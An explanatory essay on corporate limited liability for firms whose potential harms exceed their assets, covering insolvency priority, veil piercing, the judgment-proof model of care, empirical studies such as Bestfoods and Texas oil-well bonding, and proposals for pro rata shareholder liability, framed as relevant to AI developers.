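# Liability for firms whose potential harms exceed their assets: owner liability, director liability and AI developers

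## What does limited liability protect, and who loses when a firm cannot pay?

Limited liability is the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested in a company. Most of Europe and the United States adopted it during the nineteenth century. It causes little controversy in an ordinary business failure, because the people who go unpaid are mostly lenders and suppliers who knew they were dealing with a company. It is more controversial when a company injures strangers. If a plant explodes and does ten times more damage than the company is worth, the victims can divide what the company owns, but they bear the rest of the loss. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages it owes or might come to owe. Around 1990, American legal scholars worried about oil spills, toxic releases and dangerous products. The same question now arises for companies that train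 the most capable AI models. Reformers have proposed holding either the company's owners or its directors liable, and the effect of either proposal depends on the ordinary rules.

### The company and the people behind it

A company is a legal person separate from the people who own it or work for it. It can hold property, sign contracts and sue, and its debts are its own. The standard example is the 1897 English case *Salomon v Salomon*. Salomon, a London bootmaker, moved his business into a company in which six relatives held one share each and he held the rest. He also lent the company money, secured on its assets. When the company failed, its liquidator (the official who sells a failed company's assets for the creditors) tried to make Salomon pay its debts. The House of Lords refused to make him pay. Salomon had followed the formalities, so the debts belonged to the company, and his secured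 loan ranked ahead of its other debts.

Shareholders supply capital and elect the board. A controlling shareholder has enough votes to choose the board alone, and may be a founder, a family or another company. A company that controls another is its parent, and the controlled company is a subsidiary. The directors, who make up the board, take the major decisions and appoint the officers, such as the chief executive, who run the business from day to day. In a small firm two or three people often fill all these roles, while most shareholders in a large listed company do no more than vote.

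*Limited Liability and the Corporation* (Easterbrook and Fischel, 1985), the classic economic defence of limited liability, starts with an investor who pays $100 for shares and risks only that $100. Someone who buys a $100 bond from the company or sells it $100 of goods on credit also risks $100, and the managers are not liable for its debts. The protection covers only the company's obligations. A director who personally injures somebody is still liable, and so is a parent company that breaches a duty of its own. An English court, for example, held that Cape plc had owed a duty of care to a subsidiary's employee.

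### Creditors by choice and creditors by accident

A firm's creditors are the people and businesses it owes money to. Lenders, suppliers, employees and customers are voluntary creditors, because they chose to deal with the firm. A lender who doubts that the firm will repay can buy government bonds instead, so will lend only at a higher interest rate, against security, or with the owner's personal guarantee. Easterbrook and Fischel conclude that the firm pays voluntary creditors in advance for the risk of default. People harmed by an accident at the firm's plant, such as those living downwind, are involuntary creditors who never agreed to take that risk, and Easterbrook and Fischel concede that nobody compensates them for it.

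Even creditors with a contract may have little information or bargaining power to improve its terms. *Rethinking Priority Rules in Insolvency* (Casey and Gurrea-Martinez, 2026) describes employees and small suppliers as "weakly adjusting" creditors for this reason. Customers can sometimes avoid a firm whose products look dangerous, but accidents are hard to foresee, and many hurt people who have no dealings with the firm.

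An accident victim's claim usually falls under tort law, which makes people pay for wrongful harm outside any contract. Under a negligence rule, the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took reasonable care; legal systems often reserve this rule for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and for defective products. Tort law aims to compensate victims and to deter harm by making people expect to pay for it. When a firm cannot pay in full, the victim is left with part of the loss, and a firm that will never pay for all the damage has less reason to prevent it.

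### The order of payment

A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due or, under another common test, when its liabilities exceed its assets. Creditors then collect through a collective procedure instead of separately. This may be a liquidation, in which an official sells the assets and distributes the proceeds, or a reorganisation, in which the business continues, usually with reduced debts.

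What each claimant receives from an insolvent firm depends on their rank. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez, who compared the rules across countries, found that secured creditors, whose loans give them a claim on particular assets, usually come first, although some countries put employees ahead of them. Most systems rank tort victims alongside suppliers as ordinary unsecured creditors, but Spain gives them priority. The American Bankruptcy Code gives priority to the claims of people injured by drunk drivers, but not to tort claims in general. Shareholders come last, and in a liquidation they receive something only after every creditor has been paid in full.

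Suppose a company has assets of $100 million. It owes a bank $60 million, secured on its plant, and it owes its suppliers $20 million. Then an accident leaves it owing victims $180 million in damages. The bank takes its $60 million first. The remaining $40 million has to cover $200 million of unsecured claims, so suppliers and victims get 20 cents on the dollar. The victims collect $36 million and lose the other $144 million.

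The owners can reduce what victims would collect before any accident happens. Had they financed the same assets with $90 million of secured borrowing, the victims would have collected only $9 million. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the leading attack on the standard view, Hansmann and Kraakman argued that the ranking of tort claims therefore gives hazardous firms a reason to borrow more than they otherwise would. They also pointed out that owners can avoid later claims by liquidating the firm early. American state law commonly lets creditors pursue the shareholders of a dissolved company for three to five years, and only for what those shareholders received from it, while a disease caused by a product or a workplace may take far longer to appear.

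The law could instead rank victims ahead of other creditors. Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried, two American legal scholars, argued in the 1990s that full priority for secured lenders lets a firm and its bank shift risk on to people who cannot charge for bearing it. Defenders of the existing order reply that secured lending keeps credit cheap and firms liquid, which also helps unsecured creditors. Casey and Gurrea-Martinez would keep secured priority as the default and regard priority for tort victims as a second-best measure where compulsory insurance is missing or inadequate. Changing the ranking only moves the loss from one creditor to another. In the example, even victims with first claim on everything would take the whole $100 million and still be $80 million short. Reducing the total loss requires money from outside the company, most obviously from its shareholders.

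### The case for limited liability, and where it is weak

The usual objection to making shareholders pay a company's debts is that public companies could hardly function if their investors' houses and savings were at stake. Easterbrook and Fischel argue that investors with everything to lose would have to watch the managers closely. Investors would also have to watch each other, because if creditors could collect the whole debt from any shareholder, the others would bear more risk whenever a rich shareholder sold to a poor one. A share would be worth less to a wealthy buyer than to one with nothing to seize, so shares would have no single market price, and takeovers, which discipline managers, would become harder. Diversification would stop protecting investors, because someone with small stakes in fifty companies could lose everything through any one of them. Managers would therefore turn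 down risky projects that were worth undertaking.

Most of this argument is sound for lenders and suppliers, who have priced the risk and could bargain for something else if they disliked limited liability. Banks do this when they demand personal guarantees from the owners of small firms. They rarely demand them from shareholders in large firms, which Easterbrook and Fischel take as strong evidence that limited liability is efficient there. But that evidence comes from bargains between owners and voluntary creditors, in which accident victims took no part. We therefore cannot infer from the survival of limited liability in the market whether its benefits exceed the victims' losses.

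Easterbrook and Fischel argue that insurance can protect accident victims. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, but a manager has only one job and wants the company to survive. Companies therefore have some reason to buy cover for more than their own capital, and the insurer then charges them for the risk they create. This works for a fleet of lorries but is much less convincing for a catastrophe, as Easterbrook and Fischel acknowledge. Where the potential loss is extremely large, a firm may find it cheaper to pay its managers extra for the risk of bankruptcy than to pay the premium. Insurers may also decline risks that would strike many customers at once, and their policies exclude very large losses. Insurance therefore fails to protect victims of the firms whose potential harm most exceeds their assets.

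Hansmann and Kraakman went further and argued that there may be no persuasive reason to prefer limited liability for torts over a rule under which each shareholder owes only a proportional share of the shortfall. They would have kept limited liability for contract debts. They admitted that the comparison depends on facts nobody had established, and concluded firmly only that the burden of proof now lies with defenders of limited liability. Those defenders can fairly reply that individual shareholders can also go bankrupt, so some victims would not be fully compensated under any rule, and that losing worthwhile investment might harm society more than the extra care would benefit it.

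### Piercing the corporate veil

Courts can already hold a shareholder responsible for a company's obligations by disregarding the company's separateness, which is called "piercing the corporate veil." Easterbrook and Fischel wrote of it: "Like lightning, it is rare, severe, and unprincipled." But they also argued that the pattern of decisions makes more sense than the judges' language, and that courts pierce most readily where limited liability has few benefits and exposes outsiders to much risk.

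Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, tested such claims against a large collection of American decisions. He found piercing only in corporate groups and companies with few shareholders, never in a public company, and it was more likely the fewer shareholders a company had. Contrary to expectation, courts pierced less often in tort cases than in contract cases, and more often to reach an individual shareholder than to reach a parent company. Later counts conflict on tort, with some confirming Thompson's result and at least one reversing it. However, Peterson (2018), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil by Tort Creditors*, reports that nearly all the courts that distinguish tort from contract creditors say piercing should be easier for tort victims. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, in *If the Veil Doesn’t Fit*, pooled thirty years of studies and found piercing rates below Thompson's but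 no significant downward trend.

The grounds for piercing matter more here than the rate. Gevurtz, in *Do Courts Get It Right When Piercing The Corporate Veil?*, examined more than 300 decisions that went against the shareholder. In about three-quarters of them, the court could reasonably have found that someone had deceived the creditors or siphoned off the company's assets. Piercing is therefore mostly a remedy for abuse. If a company caused a disaster it could not pay for, but had misled nobody and siphoned off nothing, a court has little reason to pierce. Thin capital can count against the owners, but Thompson found that it made more difference in contract cases than in tort.

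*Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a New York case of 1966, shows how hard it can be to "pierce the veil", or hold owners liable for their company's debts. Carlton had divided a taxi business among separate companies, each with $10,000 of insurance. One of the cabs hit a pedestrian whose damages exceeded that amount, and the majority of the court refused to make Carlton pay merely because the company had too little capital. The result looks harsh, but Easterbrook and Fischel warn that routine piercing would give real one-cab firms lower costs than fleets, which tend to carry more insurance. When a large listed company causes the harm, victims have practically no chance of recovering from its ordinary shareholders through veil piercing.

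### Owners or directors

The law might also hold directors liable. They owe their duties mainly to the company, so when their misconduct costs it money, the claim against them belongs to the company. Because the board may be reluctant to sue its own members, shareholders can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company rather than to them.

The business judgment rule is an obstacle to such suits. Under this rule, courts do not second-guess directors' informed, good-faith decisions, even if they turn out disastrously. A claimant must therefore show a fault such as disloyalty, bad faith or a failure to become informed.

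Of the two remedies compared here, extended owner liability would make shareholders pay more than they invested, with or without a cap, if the company becomes insolvent or the state has to rescue it. The money would go to the creditors the company could not pay, or to the state if it paid them. Director liability would make directors and senior officers pay the company for losses that their misconduct helped to cause. They could owe this money while the company is still solvent, once its loss is large enough. Accident victims would have no direct claim to what directors and officers pay, and they would recover more because of it only if the company could not otherwise have paid them in full.

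## How does a shortage of assets weaken the incentive to prevent harm?

A firm that expects to pay for every accident it causes has a reason to prevent accidents, but no firm can pay more than it has. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000, who loses no more from an accident that leaves them owing $100,000 than from one that leaves them owing $30,000. J. S. Summers's *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant* (1983) had already analysed the effect on precautions, using a model in which people are indifferent to risk and cannot buy insurance. Shavell added risk aversion and insurance. He also distinguished how a shortage of assets distorts the decision to engage in a dangerous activity from how it distorts the level of care taken.

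### Care under strict liability

Take a firm with no debts and assets of A, which might cause a larger harm, H. It spends x on care, meaning precautions of any kind. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each further dollar reduces it by less. The cost to society is the spending on care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x)H

Efficient care, x*, is the amount that minimizes this total. At x*, the last dollar spent on care prevents one dollar of expected harm.

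A strictly liable firm pays whenever it causes an accident, but never more than A. It therefore minimises a different total:

x + p(x)A

At the socially optimal level of care, x*, the last dollar spent on care reduces expected harm by a dollar but saves the firm only A/H of a dollar, where A is the firm's assets and H is the potential harm. If its assets are a fifth of the potential harm, the firm saves 20 cents by spending that dollar, so it stops well short of x*. Firms with fewer assets take less care, and a firm with few enough assets takes none. Courts cannot correct this by awarding higher damages, because the firm already stands to lose everything it has.

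Suppose a firm with assets of $20 billion runs an operation that has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. Precautions costing $150 million a year would halve that chance. They would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, for a net gain to society of $350 million. But the firm can lose only $20 billion, so halving the risk reduces its own expected losses by only $100 million a year. That is less than the precautions cost, so the firm skips them.

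### Why negligence works with fewer assets

Under negligence, a firm that has taken due care owes nothing even if an accident happens. Shavell assumes that courts set due care at x*, so a firm that complies pays only x*. A firm that does not comply faces the same costs as under strict liability, so the least it can expect to pay is the minimum of x + p(x)A. The firm complies if x* is smaller than that minimum.

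A firm with just enough assets to pay in full, so that A equals H, can expect to pay at least x* + p(x*)H under strict liability, since x* is the amount of care that minimises the total. Complying with the negligence standard costs it only x*, because due care removes the liability altogether instead of just reducing the chance of having to pay. The firm is therefore better off by p(x*)H, the expected harm that remains even after efficient care. With fewer assets, carelessness would cost the firm less, but the advantage of complying is substantial enough that it still complies when its assets are somewhat below H. It stops complying only when its assets are so small that carelessness costs less than x*, and below that threshold it takes the same inadequate care as a strictly liable firm.

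In the example, the careless firm has a 1% chance of losing $20 billion, an expected liability of $200 million a year. Under a negligence rule, it can avoid all of that liability by spending $150 million on precautions, so it takes them.

| Firm's assets | Yearly saving from care under strict liability | Yearly saving from care under negligence | Does the firm spend $150 million on care? |
|---|---|---|---|
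| $10 billion | $50 million | $100 million | Under neither rule |
| $20 billion | $100 million | $200 million | Only under negligence |
| $40 billion | $200 million | $400 million | Under both rules |

The firm breaks even on taking care when its assets are $15 billion under negligence and $30 billion under strict liability. The strict liability figure is well below $100 billion only because the firm in the example has a single, all-or-nothing precaution. If it could choose how much to spend on care, it would spend too little under strict liability until its assets reached $100 billion.

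The advantage of negligence also depends on what victims can prove. Half of the careless firm's disasters would have happened even with the precautions. If courts could identify those disasters and excused the firm from paying for them, its expected liability would fall to $100 million and it would skip the precautions under either rule. It would also skip them if victims failed to prove carelessness in more than a quarter of disasters, because its expected liability would then fall below $150 million. Negligence is therefore least dependable where experts disagree about which precautions were reasonable, or where the accident destroys the evidence.

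### When care uses up the assets at risk

Shavell's model treats care as effort that doesn't reduce the firm's assets. In 1990 the economist T. Randolph Beard pointed out that this assumption matters, because if a firm pays for care in cash and an accident then bankrupts it, that cash would otherwise have gone to the victims. The firm bears the full cost of its precautions only if no accident happens, so care is cheaper for the firm than for society. In theory, a firm with limited assets could even take too much care.

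Suppose a strictly liable firm has assets A, less than the harm H an accident would cause, and spends x of them on precautions. If p(x) is the chance of an accident, the firm minimises x + p(x)(A − x), because an accident takes all its remaining assets. At the efficient level of spending, x*, another dollar of precautions saves the firm (A − x*)/H dollars on average by making an accident less likely. That dollar costs it only 1 − p(x*) dollars on average, because the firm would lose the dollar anyway in an accident. The firm therefore spends more than x* only if the share of the harm it couldn't pay for is smaller than the chance of an accident. If that chance is 0.5% a year, the firm spends more than x* only if it can pay more than 99.5% of the damages.

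The firm in the example can pay about 20% of the harm. Beard's effect lowers the cost of its precautions by 0.5% of $150 million, or $750,000 a year, which does not change its decision. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) follows Shavell's later work in concluding that the effect matters less the rarer the accident, and notes that it applies only to care that makes accidents less likely, not less severe. Richard MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* shows that cash precautions can also reverse the ranking of the two rules, so that strict liability produces more care than negligence, but this does not happen in the example. The effect may well be important for a small business that has frequent accidents, but it is negligible for rare disasters whose harm far exceeds the firm's assets.

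### Too much risky activity and too little insurance

A firm that cannot pay for a disaster may also run an operation whose expected harm exceeds its benefits. Suppose the operation in the example earns $300 million a year before precautions and damages, and nobody but the firm benefits. Under strict liability, the firm skips the precautions and expects to pay $200 million a year in damages, so it keeps operating for the remaining $100 million. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, so society's expected net loss is $700 million a year. If the firm could pay in full, it would close the operation under strict liability, because even with the precautions, care and expected damages would cost it $650 million a year, more than the operation earns.

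Negligence does not solve this problem. The firm spends $150 million on precautions, keeps $150 million and leaves others to bear $500 million of expected harm. A firm with unlimited assets would do the same, because a careful firm owes nothing under negligence, however harmful its business is. Negligence may be better at inducing care in a firm that is short of assets, but only strict liability makes a firm count the harm that remains after it has taken care, and it does so properly only if the firm can pay.

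Insurance would make the firm take more of the harm into account if the premium reflected the risk, but a firm short of assets has little reason to buy it. Full cover for the operation, with precautions in place, would cost at least $500 million a year, and $400 million of that would pay for harm the firm would never bear. If the firm goes uninsured and takes no precautions, it expects to lose only $200 million. Shavell shows that a firm indifferent to risk will buy no cover in this position, while a firm that dislikes risk will buy cover only if its assets are above a critical level. Under a negligence rule, it will buy none if it trusts the courts to recognise due care, because taking care is a cheaper way to avoid liability. The law can require insurance or a minimum level of assets, as Shavell (2005) discusses in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, but either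 requirement may shut out some firms that ought to operate.

### Debt and gambling near insolvency

If the firm has debts, unlike in the example so far, its owners can lose only what is left after the lenders' claims. Suppose the $20 billion firm owes lenders $19 billion, so the owners' stake is $1 billion. An outsider would put the careless firm's expected liability at $200 million a year, but the owners face a 1% annual chance of losing $1 billion, which is an expected loss of only $10 million a year. They will not spend $150 million to avoid a disaster, even under a negligence rule.

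Owners in this position may also prefer a bad gamble to a safe business, which economists call risk-shifting. For example, an investment might have an even chance of gaining $4 billion or losing $6 billion, for an average loss of $1 billion. If it succeeds, the owners' stake grows from $1 billion to $5 billion. If it fails, they lose their $1 billion and the lenders lose the other $5 billion. The gamble therefore raises the average value of the owners' stake to $2.5 billion, at the lenders' expense.

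Researchers disagree about whether firms behave like this. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) cites several studies that found risk-shifting and several that did not. Lenders can forbid risky investments in the loan contract, and Trout suggests that a firm that wants to survive takes more care as the threat of insolvency grows. Neither reliably protects accident victims. For instance, a secured lender may lose very little in a disaster, so it may have little reason to restrict the firm's risks.

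### Moving hazards into thin companies

A rich firm can limit its liability by moving its dangerous operation into a subsidiary with fewer assets. If the $20 billion firm had no debts and gave such a subsidiary $1 billion of assets, a disaster would normally cost the group $1 billion. The expected liability of the careless subsidiary would be $10 million a year, far too little to justify $150 million of precautions under either rule. The reorganisation would therefore remove the incentive that negligence had given the group. Courts can pierce the corporate veil and hold the parent liable, but they seldom do so unless the case involves deception or the siphoning off of assets.

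Lawyers call this separation of valuable property from dangerous activity "asset partitioning". Lynn LoPucki, an American law professor, argued in *The Death of Liability* (1996) that firms could combine it with secured borrowing to defeat liability altogether. Asset partitioning should be most attractive where courts rarely make parent companies pay for their subsidiaries' liabilities. *Managing risk in corporate groups* (Belenzon, Lee and Patacconi, 2023) argues that corporate groups in such countries can contain risk better by setting up more of their units as separate companies. A study of chemical companies in the United States, described in the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*, found that one extra layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This correlation may exist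 simply because companies with dirtier businesses have more complicated structures.

A firm can also hand dangerous work to an independent company. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that this is especially tempting when workers fall ill long after exposure, because a small company has years to pay out its profits and close before anyone sues. They used a regression to study the entry of small firms across the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability rules changed. They report elsewhere that these changes were linked to substantial changes in the entry of small corporations in risky sectors. Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, found that where the legal threat from workers' exposure to hazardous materials was greater, firms were less likely to keep successive stages of production in-house,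 and small firms did more of the production.

Entry by small firms is only indirect evidence that firms are avoiding liability, because liability may also raise established producers' costs and make room for newcomers that can pay damages. Not all later studies have found more small firms. Alberini and Austin's *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared accidental pollution releases across American states as the states adopted strict liability for polluters. It concluded that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, so liability does deter some harm. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes because they were partly sheltered from liability, but their number had not necessarily grown. Ringleb and Wiggins's study therefore supports the idea that liability changes who does dangerous work, but it does not establish that firms reorganised to avoid paying.

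### Evidence from parent companies and lenders

Akey and Appel have a better test, because a court ruling changed the liability of some parent companies and left others almost unaffected. Under the American Superfund law of 1980, the government can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, which can cost more than a company has. The chemical company Lyondell, for example, faced a claim of $4.8 billion and filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of the claim. Before 1998, federal appeal courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site. Some held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it only had the power to. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected those tests and held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had operated the polluting facility itself.

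The ruling gave new protection to parents of plants in the regions with the broader tests. Akey and Appel compared those plants with plants in regions where the narrow rule already applied, using a sample of 6,953 parent companies. In the five years after the ruling, toxic ground pollution at the affected plants rose by about 5–9% relative to the others. A general decline in one company or industry cannot easily explain this result, because Akey and Appel compared plants that share a parent and plants that use the same chemicals. They also found that the affected plants cut investment in cleaner production processes by 15–17%. Output and employment showed no detectable change, so increased production does not explain the rise in pollution.

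The increase was concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay, as the theory predicts. It was also concentrated among parents that already had environmental liabilities or were close to financial distress, and among firms whose executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price. The last result suggests that managers' personal incentives affect how a firm responds when its owners are protected from liability. Shares in the parents most exposed to the decision gained about 1% around the hearing, so investors seem to have valued the protection.

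This is direct evidence that making a controlling owner pay changes behaviour. Shavell argued that extending liability to other parties reduces risk to the degree that they have assets at stake and can control the injurer. A parent company usually has both assets and control, but an ordinary shareholder in a large listed firm has almost no control, so the result may not apply to dispersed shareholders. The study also concerns routine pollution rather than sudden disasters, and a plant can reduce routine pollution by modifying its equipment. Akey and Appel acknowledge that they cannot rigorously calculate in their setting whether society gained or lost overall.

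A similar pattern appears among lenders. A 1996 US law reduced lenders' exposure to the costs of cleaning up property that they held as collateral. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2026) compared firms whose lenders benefited more from the change with firms whose lenders benefited less. Firms whose lenders faced less environmental liability polluted more and cut investment in pollution control by 14.7%, while production and employment changed little. Lenders that faced more liability offered less favourable terms, which gave borrowers a financial reason to pollute less. This suggests that lenders can pass the cost of harm on to borrowers, but only if they bear some of it themselves.

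### Evidence from Texas oil producers

The most detailed test concerns oil and gas operators that really were small. Wells should be plugged at the end of their lives, but an operator that goes bankrupt can leave the state with an unplugged "orphan" well. In 2001, Texas passed a law that made operators post a bond, which guarantees that money will be available if the operator does not meet its obligations. Bond sellers have a reason to charge more to operators that are likely to default. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law to measure how bankruptcy protection had affected the industry.

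The rule took effect in March 2002, and each operator had to comply when its annual licence next came up for renewal. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose when the rule would apply to them, and Boomhower could compare firms just before and just after it did. The share of operators leaving the industry rose from roughly 10% by about 5 or 6 percentage points. Among the smallest fifth of operators, 28.3% left in the year from March 2002, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share barely changed, from 7.0% to 7.1%. Output at the smallest four-fifths of firms fell by about 5% when they became bonded. In the years before and after, the same comparison showed no measurable effect of licence renewal.

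Environmental results also improved. The number of orphan wells left by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about three, and the average rate of rule violations fell by about 23%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones. It attributes the improvement partly to better practices and partly to the departure of the drillers with the worst records. Most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, although Boomhower found that some high-cost production disappeared, and the harm from that production may have exceeded its benefit.

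Bankruptcy protection had therefore kept some firms in business that could not have paid for the risks they created. Shavell's model predicts this excess of risky activity, and it came with worse care. But four-fifths of the operators had annual revenue of about $1 million or less in 2010 dollars, and much of the harm was foreseeable cleanup costs. A company with billions in assets can pay for a leaking well, and Trout says that for such companies the shortage of assets matters only in large catastrophes. None of these studies has data on how firms prepare for a catastrophe they have never had.

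### New tests of an old escape route

Bonds did not end the problem in Texas. Cowan (2026) reports in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* that the bill for plugging and cleaning up the state's orphan wells has reached a record $202 million, because there are more of them, they are deeper and the work costs more. One reason may be that wells pass from the firms best able to pay for this work to firms less able to.

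*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of oil and gas well transfers between 1992 and 2023 and found that low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value firms. Large firms may sell these wells to escape the cost of plugging them, or small firms may have lower costs and be able to run old wells that large firms would close. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's description of the study, *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026), plugging a typical well costs between $22,000 and $180,000, and recently transferred wells were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than others. Transferred wells went on to produce similar amounts, so extra output does not readily explain why fewer of them were plugged. The evidence favours at least some avoidance of liability, although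 firms chose which wells to sell, and those wells may have differed in ways the data do not capture.

A shortage of assets can also discourage public authorities from enforcing the law. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Macey, Baer and Drall, 2026) describes fossil fuel companies with environmental liabilities so large that regulators hesitate to act against them, because a cleanup order could push the company into liquidation and leave the state with the abandoned wells and mines. When regulators don't enforce the rules, the company keeps operating without meeting its cleanup obligations.

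## How would owners be made to pay beyond their investment?

When the US Supreme Court shielded parent companies from some of their subsidiaries' cleanup costs, those subsidiaries polluted more. A law that exposed owners to such costs should have the opposite effect. But a parent is a single owner, while a large listed company may have many thousands of shareholders who trade every day, live in different countries and know little about the business. A law that makes them liable must specify which of them count as owners, how much each one owes, what event triggers the liability and who collects the money.

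### A share of the whole shortfall

Under the most demanding rule, proposed by Hansmann and Kraakman, shareholders would pay accident victims all the damages that the company's assets can't cover, with no upper limit. If liability were joint and several, as it is in partnerships, victims could collect the whole sum from any one shareholder. If it were pro rata, shareholders would each owe only in proportion to their shares. Suppose a wealthy investor owns 5% of a hotel company, two hoteliers with little money own the rest, and a fire causes $200 million more damage than the company can pay. The investor could owe the full $200 million under joint and several liability, but only $10 million under pro rata liability.

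The victims of that fire would do better under joint and several liability, because the hoteliers cannot pay their $190 million. Hansmann and Kraakman still choose the pro rata rule because it answers much of Easterbrook and Fischel's case against unlimited liability. Under this rule, a shareholder's bill doesn't depend on how rich the others are, so shareholders don't need to monitor each other's wealth. A share also carries the same expected liability for every buyer who can pay, so it can keep a single market price, and investors can still spread their risk over many companies. But nobody covers the portion owed by an owner who cannot pay.

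Lenders and suppliers would still have no claim on shareholders, but they would now be paid before accident victims unless they had agreed otherwise with the company. The company in the first section had $100 million of assets and owed $60 million to a bank, $20 million to suppliers and $180 million to victims. The bank and the suppliers would receive their $80 million in full, the victims would get the remaining $20 million, and the shareholders would owe the victims another $160 million. An investor with 1% of the shares would owe $1.6 million. Before the accident the company was worth $20 million after its debts, so that stake was worth about $200,000. The more heavily a company borrows, the more its shareholders can owe for each dollar their shares are worth.

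### Fixing the date and collecting the money

Because shares change hands constantly, the law must specify which shareholders are liable. The simplest rule is to charge whoever holds the shares when a court gives judgment, but that could be years after the accident, and by then every solvent shareholder would have sold to someone without assets. Charging whoever held the shares when the harm occurred would stop shareholders from avoiding liability by selling. But that rule is unworkable for a product like asbestos, which injures people gradually over ten or twenty years, and it would leave anyone who had ever owned the shares at risk of liability for harm nobody had yet discovered.

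As a compromise, Hansmann and Kraakman would hold liable whoever owns shares at the earliest of three moments: when victims file their claims, when managers learn that such claims are highly probable, or when the company dissolves without a successor that takes on its obligations. The managers could announce the date themselves. If they didn't, or chose one that was too late, a court could set it at the victims' request. Anyone who bought shares after that date would owe nothing for the accident, so trading could resume.

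This creates a conflict between old and new shareholders. The new ones could run down the company's assets, or reject a reasonable settlement, knowing that their predecessors would pay whatever the company could not. Hansmann and Kraakman would make the managers responsible for preventing this, perhaps by buying retroactive insurance, which covers harm that has already happened but whose final cost is uncertain. The best-known such policy was bought after a fire at an MGM hotel. But no insurer would sell a company affordable cover for an accident that is already likely to bankrupt it.

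Hansmann and Kraakman argue that a court could collect from thousands of shareholders, which critics doubted, because bankruptcy trustees already collect debts from thousands of customers of failed firms. Shareholders could dispute little except whether they held the shares on the chosen date, and the court could add the cost of collection to the bills of those who contested and lost. Hansmann and Kraakman also expect the bills to be bearable, because they think that even in a catastrophe, the damages beyond a listed company's value would seldom be more than five times that value. On that assumption, someone with a $100,000 portfolio and 5% of it in the company would lose $25,000, and an institution with 0.2% of its assets in the company would lose 1% of them. The multiple of five is a guess, and the shareholders in the example above owed eight times what their shares had been worth, although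 the damages were not especially large for an industrial disaster.

### Whether shareholders can influence the risk

Hansmann and Kraakman argue that shareholder liability would reduce harm through the share price, even though a small investor in a chemical company has no say in how it maintains its valves. If shareholders faced the full cost of a disaster, shares in dangerous companies would fall, and managers whose pay and jobs depend on the share price would have a reason to reduce the danger. Even if managers ignored the fall, these companies would find it harder to raise money, and fewer of them would exist.

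They also point out that the objection would rule out ordinary corporate liability, which almost nobody wants to abolish. Suppose a company with $2 billion of net assets causes $3 billion of damage. If its shareholders should escape the last $1 billion because they do not control the managers, the same reasoning would spare them the first $2 billion, which they lose as their shares fall in value. This is a good answer to the claim that shareholder liability is useless in principle, but it does not show how strongly managers would react. Akey and Appel studied only parent companies, so the best test for dispersed shareholders is the record of American banks under double liability, which the next section describes.

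Another worry is that investors would leave the stock market. Hansmann and Kraakman compare them to motorists, who risk unlimited liability whenever they drive and seldom think it worth buying exceptionally high insurance cover. The comparison is imperfect, since a motorist controls the car and most shareholders have little control over the company. Hansmann and Kraakman concede that large stakes in hazardous companies would become riskier to hold, so takeovers would be rarer and those companies would lose some of their most attentive owners. They expect this loss to be much smaller than the gain from making dangerous firms pay for the harm they cause, though they have no measurements of either.

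### Shares that drift out of reach

Hansmann and Kraakman regard evasion as more serious than any of this. They worry about "high rollers", people rich enough to buy a hazardous business with borrowed money but far too poor to pay for a disaster. In a similar case from oil shipping, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 1990 that a Texas oil trader was offering to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, for at least 20 cents a barrel. He planned to sell his American holdings and move his family to Switzerland to keep his own assets away from American courts.

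Probably few people could do this, because a high roller needs a large fortune, the skill to run the business and an unusual indifference to bankruptcy. Banks are also reluctant to lend against a specialised chemical plant, which is worth little to anyone else, so the buyer would have to put in a good deal of personal money. Tankers and hotels are easier to borrow against, so for those businesses Hansmann and Kraakman would also require insurance or a minimum level of capital.

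The American law professor Joseph Grundfest argued in 1992 that ordinary trading would defeat the rule on a much larger scale. Investors whom no court could reach would come to own the dangerous companies, while everyone else owned safe ones. The two groups could then use financial contracts with each other to recreate the mix of risks they would have held under limited liability. Share prices would barely reflect the potential damages, because the people holding the dangerous shares would never pay them. *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1992) sets out Grundfest's argument and replies to it.

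Grundfest described several ways investors could avoid shareholders' liability. A company could raise money through convertible bonds and similar securities, which rise in value with the shares but are not legally shares. A bank could set up a fund that owned only shares in one dangerous company, and sell investors debt and options in the fund. Hansmann and Kraakman think courts could deal with both by treating the investors as shareholders whenever the arrangement served mainly to avoid liability. They add that replacing even 90% of a company's shares with other securities might save it nothing if hundreds or thousands of solvent people still held the rest. Courts already decide in tax cases whether a supposed loan is really an investment, so they could plausibly treat investors in blatant schemes as shareholders. This is less plausible when a company had ordinary reasons to issue convertible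 bonds that also reduced its exposure.

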